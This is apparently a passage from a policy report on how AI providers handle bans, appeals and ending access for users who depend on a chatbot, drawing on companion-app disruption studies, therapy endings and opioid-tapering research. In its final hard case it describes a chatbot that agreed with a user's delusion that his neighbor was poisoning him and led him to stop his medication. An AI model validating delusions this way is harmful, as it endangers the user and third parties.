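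| A hearing before the cut-off for the 1% with most to lose | 114,000 | 30 minutes | About 55 staff |
| A person reviews every appeal, as under Article 20 | 398,000 | 30 minutes | About 190 staff |
| An outside body hears one in ten failed appeals, as under Article 21 | 35,600 | €95 | About €3.4 million |
| Two people audit a random sample of bans | 2,000 | 30 minutes per person | About two staff |

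Having a person decide every ban would cost by far the most, and most of the work would go into confirming that accounts banned for spam were sending it. A company that can serve millions of people can afford the other four. The audit should come first because it is the cheapest and would show whether the others are worth expanding. If it found, for example, that software was wrong in 0.2% of spam bans and 15% of bans for living in an unsupported country, the provider could leave spam bans to software and have people check the country bans.

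A better appeals process would also attract more appeals, some from people who want to waste the provider's money. A spammer who took the bans on 400 accounts to an outside body could cost the provider €38,000 in fees. The provider could ask the body to treat linked accounts as one dispute, or the body could charge a small deposit and refund it to anyone who wins. Appeals Centre Europe set its deposit at €5, which would deter few innocent users but would make the spammer risk €2,000. Someone who can't pay online, perhaps because a thief has emptied their bank account, should be able to ask for a waiver.

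## Ending access for people who depend on it

Even a fair appeals process will sometimes uphold a decision to cut off a user. If the user depends on the system, the provider must then decide how to end their access without doing more harm than necessary.

### Who depends on a system, and how a provider can find out

A user may depend on a system emotionally. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 users of the companion app Replika, who reported feeling closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not closer than to a close relative. In a second survey, 120 users expected to mourn losing their Replika more than losing a favorite car, app or game character, but somewhat less than losing a pet. The researchers recruited both groups from online communities for Replika's fans, so casual users are probably less attached.

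Some people depend on an AI system to manage their health, communicate or work with a disability, or do their job. A man with bipolar disorder may use a chatbot to track his sleep and notice the first signs of mania. A woman whose speech is hard to understand after a stroke may type three words and have the chatbot turn them into a message. A translator may need it to finish 300 pages promised to a client by Friday. These needs can overlap, as for a paralegal with severe dyslexia who couldn't keep her job without the system.

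A provider could ask users whether they depend on its service. British energy companies keep a Priority Services Register, which customers can join if, for example, they are disabled or rely on medical equipment at home. An AI provider could offer a similar setting, with an optional box for the reason, and ask again when it notifies someone of a suspension. It could let only the staff who handle restrictions see the answers. Asking is less intrusive than scoring everyone's messages for loneliness, illness and disability, which would give the provider some of the most sensitive facts about millions of people, most of whom it will never ban. A person should quickly review the case of anyone who ticks the box, but ticking it shouldn't protect an account from a ban, because fraudsters would tick it too.

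Some dependent users won't say that they are dependent, perhaps because they are ashamed. Reviewers who read an account's history before a ban can note signs of dependence without searching anyone else's messages.

### What happened when companions changed or disappeared

Researchers have mostly studied cases in which a company changed or closed a product for many users at once. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 such disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, the company withdrew a whole service, a character or a model. The others included limits on chat time, new safety filters and changes to the underlying model. Companies most often acted for safety or to satisfy regulators and other outside bodies, such as app stores. They gave users adequate notice in only 10 cases and practical help with the transition in 8.

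The researchers analyzed the 19 disruptions that had an identifiable start date and enough discussion. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities devoted to the products, written between 90 days before each disruption and 14 days after. Software labeled each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and scored its grief-related language.

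The researchers then estimated what would have happened without the disruption. They started from each community's usual level and trend, and adjusted for changes on the same days in three unaffected communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. For day *t*, counted from the disruption, a simplified version of their model is:

log-odds of a sign = baseline + trend × *t* + controls + jump + change in trend × *t*

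The last two terms apply only from day 0 onward. The jump is the immediate effect, and the change in trend shows whether that effect grows or fades. The odds are the chance that a post shows the sign divided by the chance that it doesn't. Fitting all 19 events together let the researchers estimate an average jump and test whether certain features of a disruption made it larger.

In an average disruption, the odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, of anxiety by 10.1% and of stress by 5.8%. These are relative increases, so if 1% of posts had shown suicidal expression before, the share would rise to about 1.11%. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for anxiety runs from almost no increase to 21%, and for suicidal expression from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The researchers still report an increase in suicidal expression because their method limits how often they get the direction of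 an effect wrong and does not require every interval to exclude zero.

Users reacted worse when they lost something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. Compared with other disruptions, these losses multiplied the odds of suicidal expression by a further 1.46 (interval 1.10 to 1.91) and of loneliness by 1.35. A lack of practical help multiplied the odds of loneliness by 1.49 (interval 1.07 to 2.08), but that difference shrank by almost 4% a day and would disappear in about ten days if the trend continued. Poor communication made no clear difference at first, but signs of depression then grew by about 1.4% a day relative to well-announced disruptions.

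These figures describe communities, so they can't show how many individuals became suicidal. A community may look more distressed because its contented members have stopped posting or because a few upset ones post often. In earlier tests, the labeling software was wrong about one time in ten, and it might mislabel the many posts about a chatbot's "death". If users hadn't lost the companion altogether, the researchers included a disruption only when people had visibly objected to it, which probably makes the average reaction look stronger. Two weeks is also too short to show who recovers.

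De Freitas and colleagues found that the share of Reddit posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 of 3,072) to 0.65% (63 of 9,721) after Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. Moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Of these, 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, and 32 of those 34 blamed the changes to Replika.

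In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 26 people talk to an AI companion, then ended the interaction either suddenly or after a warning. People who got the warning felt less loss, especially less sadness, and those most attached to the companion benefited most. Giving a warning takes almost no effort, so even a small experiment is a reason to do it. But if the researchers divided participants evenly by warning and by attachment, each group had only six or seven people. A brief attachment in an experiment is also a weak substitute for one that has lasted a year.

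How final a loss seems may also affect how people respond to it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 Reddit posts by people whose relationship with a chatbot had ended or changed. Users who thought they could get the companion back often kept trying to repair it. One described reloading old conversations into a new chatbot and watching it "glitch, and die again". Users who had chosen to leave more often wrote as though the matter was closed. They may already have been ready to leave, however, so the choice itself may not have caused the closure.

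### What carries over to a ban

A ban could hurt more than a product change, because the accusation may leave the user too ashamed to tell anyone. A banned user also usually has nobody to protest with, whereas Replika's users could complain together, and the company restored the old version for existing customers within about two months. But most banned accounts probably belong to people with no attachment to the system, so the average ban may cause much less distress than the end of a companion app.

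The studies support the claim that some attached users suffer when a company takes a companion away. They can't show how often a ban causes such suffering, or how much an accusation adds to it. They also don't show that going without AI is harmful in itself. The ChatGPT users who agreed to give up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

An appeal may create the uncertainty that kept some of Poonsiriwong's users trying to repair their companions. Banned users should still be able to appeal, but the provider should give them a date for the decision and tell them when it is final. Until then, the provider should preserve the companion's settings and memory. Otherwise a user could win the appeal and get back an account with the companion's memory erased.

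### Planned endings and psychotherapy

In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) use the title term for distress, grief or anxiety after an AI system that supports someone's mental health stops working or gets much worse. They classify endings by whether the company planned them and whether it warned the user. The examples in the table apply this scheme to accounts.

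| Planned? | User warned? | Kelly and colleagues' term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Guided offboarding | In May, a provider tells a user that companion chat will end on June 30 |
| Yes | No | Silent discontinuation | Staff decide on Monday to close an account on Friday, and the user finds out on Friday |
| No | Yes | Emergency offboarding | A security breach forces a service to close in 48 hours, and the company tells everyone |
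| No | No | Abrupt loss | A provider finds a plan for an attack and closes the account at once |

Silent discontinuation is the hardest way of ending access to justify because the provider had time to warn the user. Sometimes the provider has a good reason not to, such as when a fraudster would use the extra days to empty more bank accounts. If a dependent user poses no such danger, the provider should use that time to prepare them for losing access.

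Kelly and colleagues use the end of psychotherapy as their model for a good ending. A therapist and client normally plan the last sessions, in which they review the client's progress and discuss how the client will cope alone. In one study the paper cites, clients who had agreed to end therapy felt prepared, while those whose counselor forced the ending were more often disappointed and worried. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists must stop therapy when a client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. They must first discuss the ending with the client and, where appropriate, suggest other therapists, unless the client or whoever pays for the therapy makes this impossible.

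The comparison has limits, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. A therapist has professional duties and ideally negotiates the ending with the client, while a company may end a service because its funding has run out. A therapist can also see how the client takes the news. Therapy is meant from the start to help the client manage without it, but a companion app that charges by the month earns more if the user never does. Many users of general chatbots never thought of themselves as being in therapy. A lonely man who liked discussing football with a chatbot may find it patronizing if the chatbot starts reviewing his progress.

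Kelly and colleagues have not validated their framework. They also suggest that continuing a service may be better than even a well-planned ending. This suggestion gives a provider that has to stop one harmful use a reason to leave the rest of the account open where it safely can.

If the user has a human therapist, the therapist can do some of the preparation. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians to ask, without judgment, whether a chatbot matters to the patient. Clinicians who recommend an AI tool should also find out how the patient could export data from it and how care would continue if the tool changed or disappeared. This advice, too, is untested.

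### Evidence from opioid tapering

A taper is a planned, gradual reduction of access. Doctors have had mixed results with similar reductions in opioid painkillers, even though a taper sounds kinder than a sudden stop. After American health officials issued a guideline in 2016, many more doctors began reducing the doses of patients who had taken these drugs for years. Opioids cause physical withdrawal, and nobody has shown an equivalent for chatbots. The comparison is therefore useful for testing the assumption that a gradual ending is safe, but not for predicting how a chatbot user will react.

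Stopping opioid treatment appeared to be riskier the longer a patient had been treated. ACP Internist's *Stopping opioid treatment linked to increased risk of death from overdose* (2020) describes a study of nearly 1.4 million American veterans, of whom 57% stopped taking opioids and 2,887 died of overdose or suicide. NHS's *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment* compares the death rates of patients who stopped and patients who did not, and gives hazard ratios of 1.67 for people treated for 30 days or less and 6.77 for those treated for more than 400 days. But doctors may stop prescribing because a patient is already misusing the drug or has other problems, which could explain part of the difference in death rates.

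*Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) reduced that problem by excluding patients who showed signs of misuse. It used insurance records for almost 200,000 people on stable doses. Over about ten months, 0.96% of those who kept the same dose had an overdose or a suicidal crisis, compared with 1.10% of those whose dose fell gradually and 1.28% of those who stopped abruptly. The increase for tapering is about one extra case for every 670 patients. The figure for abrupt stopping was too imprecise to distinguish from either of the others, so the study doesn't show whether tapering was safer than stopping at once.

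A taper can also prolong the harm. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, compared crisis rates in the same 19,377 patients before and after a taper, leaving out the first year after it began. Emergency visits and hospital stays for overdose or withdrawal rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 100 patients a year, and those for mental health crises rose from 3.0 to 4.4. The researchers had expected fewer crises once that difficult first year was over.

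The results depended on where the taper ended. Overdoses were 1.93 times as frequent as before among patients whose dose was back near its starting level, but not clearly more frequent among those who had stopped completely. Doctors may have raised the dose again for patients who were doing badly, so a failed taper may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause. However, the CDC (2022), the American public health agency, cites a study in which varying doses were a risk factor for overdose, while stopping for at least three months was associated with about half the risk. Patients whose taper stalls and reverses may go through withdrawal repeatedly without completing it.

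Other studies found benefits for some patients. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* reports that, among people who had only recently begun long-term, high-dose treatment, those who began to taper within three months had fewer overdoses over the next year. That suggests acting before dependence is well established, which for a companion app would mean setting limits in the first weeks rather than after the second year.

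American guidance now warns against stopping opioids suddenly. The FDA (2019), which regulates medicines, reported serious withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide among some physically dependent patients after doctors abruptly stopped their opioids or cut the dose. It required new instructions for tapering doses gradually to suit each patient. Medical Xpress' *Don't suddenly stop taking a prescribed opioid, FDA warns* (2019) adds that patients may look for the drugs elsewhere, and that others may mistake this for drug abuse. A user who loses a chatbot with good safeguards may similarly turn to one with none.

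Researchers still know little about why some patients die after a taper. *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* describes a plan to interview bereaved families and read medical records to learn what else was happening in the patients' lives.

### A plan for ending access

A provider that must end a dependent user's access can choose from several measures. None has good evidence from people who lost an account.

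| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Advance warning | Reduced feelings of loss in an experiment with 26 people |
| Taper with a fixed end date | Untested for AI; mixed results for opioids |
| Export of chats and memory | Untested alone; part of the practical help linked to less loneliness on Reddit |
| Referral to a person or service | Untested after the loss of an AI system |
| Farewell session | Untested |
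| Refund | Untested as a way to reduce distress |
| Accessible substitute for a disabled user | Untested; the case for it is practical |

Do and colleagues counted a disruption as supported if the company offered at least one form of practical help, such as an export, a refund or a farewell, so their result can't show which kind helped.

A taper suits emotional dependence better than other kinds of dependence. Suppose the widower who talks to a companion character every evening keeps evading the block on sexual content, and the provider decides to end his companion chats. It could set a final date four weeks away and shorten the chats after two weeks, much as Character.AI lowered its daily limit for minors. He could keep using the system for letters and bills throughout. The provider shouldn't move the date each time he asks, since that could recreate the stalled taper. If he is in crisis,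 the provider can pause the taper and help him reach someone.

Gradually reducing access wouldn't help the software firm, which can't test a replacement properly while its current product is failing, or the blind woman, who gains nothing from half an evening's access. For both, the old service should overlap with the new one.

Anthropic lets banned users on its Free, Pro and Max plans export their data, but it doesn't specify which violations limit what they can export. It should, so that users know whether an incomplete file is deliberate. Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, went further when it shut down, releasing software intended to keep the robots' basic functions working without the company's servers.

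A useful export includes custom instructions, uploaded files and the system's saved memories about the user, in a format other software can read. Kelly and colleagues suggest adding a short summary with the user's goals and a plan for coping. But an archive may keep someone attached, as it did for the person who kept reloading old conversations. That is a reason to let users choose a summary, the full record or nothing, and to give them several months to decide.

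A farewell session would let the user ask questions and say goodbye. Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed, but not tested, screens in which a companion drawn as a cloud reminds the user of friendships they have built and explains that the connection is ending. The character should never plead to stay or claim to be dying. A user who believes the character is a trapped person should not get a farewell from it, and a plain message from the company would be safer.

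Among Replika's users, posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 before the change to 321 afterward. If a user has broken no rule but the provider ends access because of unsafe reliance, it should refund the unused part of the subscription. It should also refund a long subscription that a user bought for a feature the provider later removed.

Before closing a disabled user's account, the provider should find out which task the person relies on and name a substitute that works with their equipment. A blind user might try Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. A link to a chatbot that doesn't work with her screen reader would be useless. If no substitute is ready, the provider should keep that function running while the user looks for one, unless the function itself is the danger. American disability law requires many businesses to make reasonable changes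 to their policies for disabled customers, although courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that operate only online.

### A user who is both dependent and dangerous

In the hardest case, a man talks to a chatbot for six hours a day and has told it that he couldn't live without it. He stopped taking his medication because of the chatbot, and he believes his neighbor is poisoning him. He now asks how to get into the neighbor's house, and trained reviewers think he may attack the neighbor.

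The provider must immediately stop helping him plan an attack, not answer fewer questions about the neighbor's locks each week. Opioid guidance makes a similar exception to gradual tapering. The National Academies' *Evaluating the Effects of Opioids and Benzodiazepines on All-Cause Mortality in Veterans* (2023) quotes a 2017 guideline under which doctors should avoid abrupt discontinuation "unless required for immediate safety concerns".

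It is less clear whether he should lose everything else. In the earlier invented example, a 1% chance that a user was dangerous justified a ban, because banning a dangerous user would prevent 99 times the harm that banning an innocent one would do. If losing the service would hurt a dependent user ten times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold rises to about 9%. Blocking his questions about the neighbor and her house harms him very little, so the provider can do that on much weaker evidence. A provider might therefore restrict a dependent user early and ban them only when the evidence is stronger.

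A user's dependence is just as real when danger is involved, and the two may occur together. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, a study of patients in British Columbia, found that stopping opioids was associated with more overdoses. The link was stronger in people with opioid use disorder, whom a worried doctor might be quickest to cut off. Among people with the disorder who had not recently been prescribed medication for it, tapering was associated with fewer overdoses than continuing opioids. HPSJ's *Drug Safety Communication*, a health plan's summary of the FDA's advice, tells doctors who stop opioids because they suspect the disorder to evaluate and treat the patient, or refer them to someone who can.

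For the man who fears his neighbor, the equivalent is to get a person involved before the ban takes full effect, if there is time. The provider should tell the police or a mental health crisis team about the threat, and warn them that he is about to lose something he relies on and may be suicidal. It could keep a restricted conversation open for the few hours they need to reach him, if staff are watching and the model refuses to discuss the neighbor except to challenge the delusion. If the model starts agreeing with him again, staff should end the conversation at once.

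The provider need not warn him in advance or gradually withdraw anything that could help him attack. He also loses the farewell session, because a goodbye from a character he trusts might feed the delusion. He keeps the crisis contacts, a truthful explanation (delayed if the police need time), an appeal, and a referral to human help. Dialysis patients keep some protections even when a clinic discharges them for a severe threat, and he likewise still needs help whatever he has done. He should also get a refund for anything he has paid for and can no longer use, since that endangers nobody.

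The provider should take more care with his export. It should give him his photographs, his work and his own notes about his health, but withhold any instructions for getting into the house. It should also withhold the messages in which the chatbot agreed that his neighbor was poisoning him, at least until he recovers, because he might read them as proof. It should preserve the full record for his appeal and any investigation, and let a lawyer or doctor acting for him ask to see it.

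He may threaten to kill himself if the provider goes ahead. The provider should treat that as an emergency and try to get someone to him quickly, but it shouldn't restore the help he was using to plan an attack, because that would put the neighbor back in danger.
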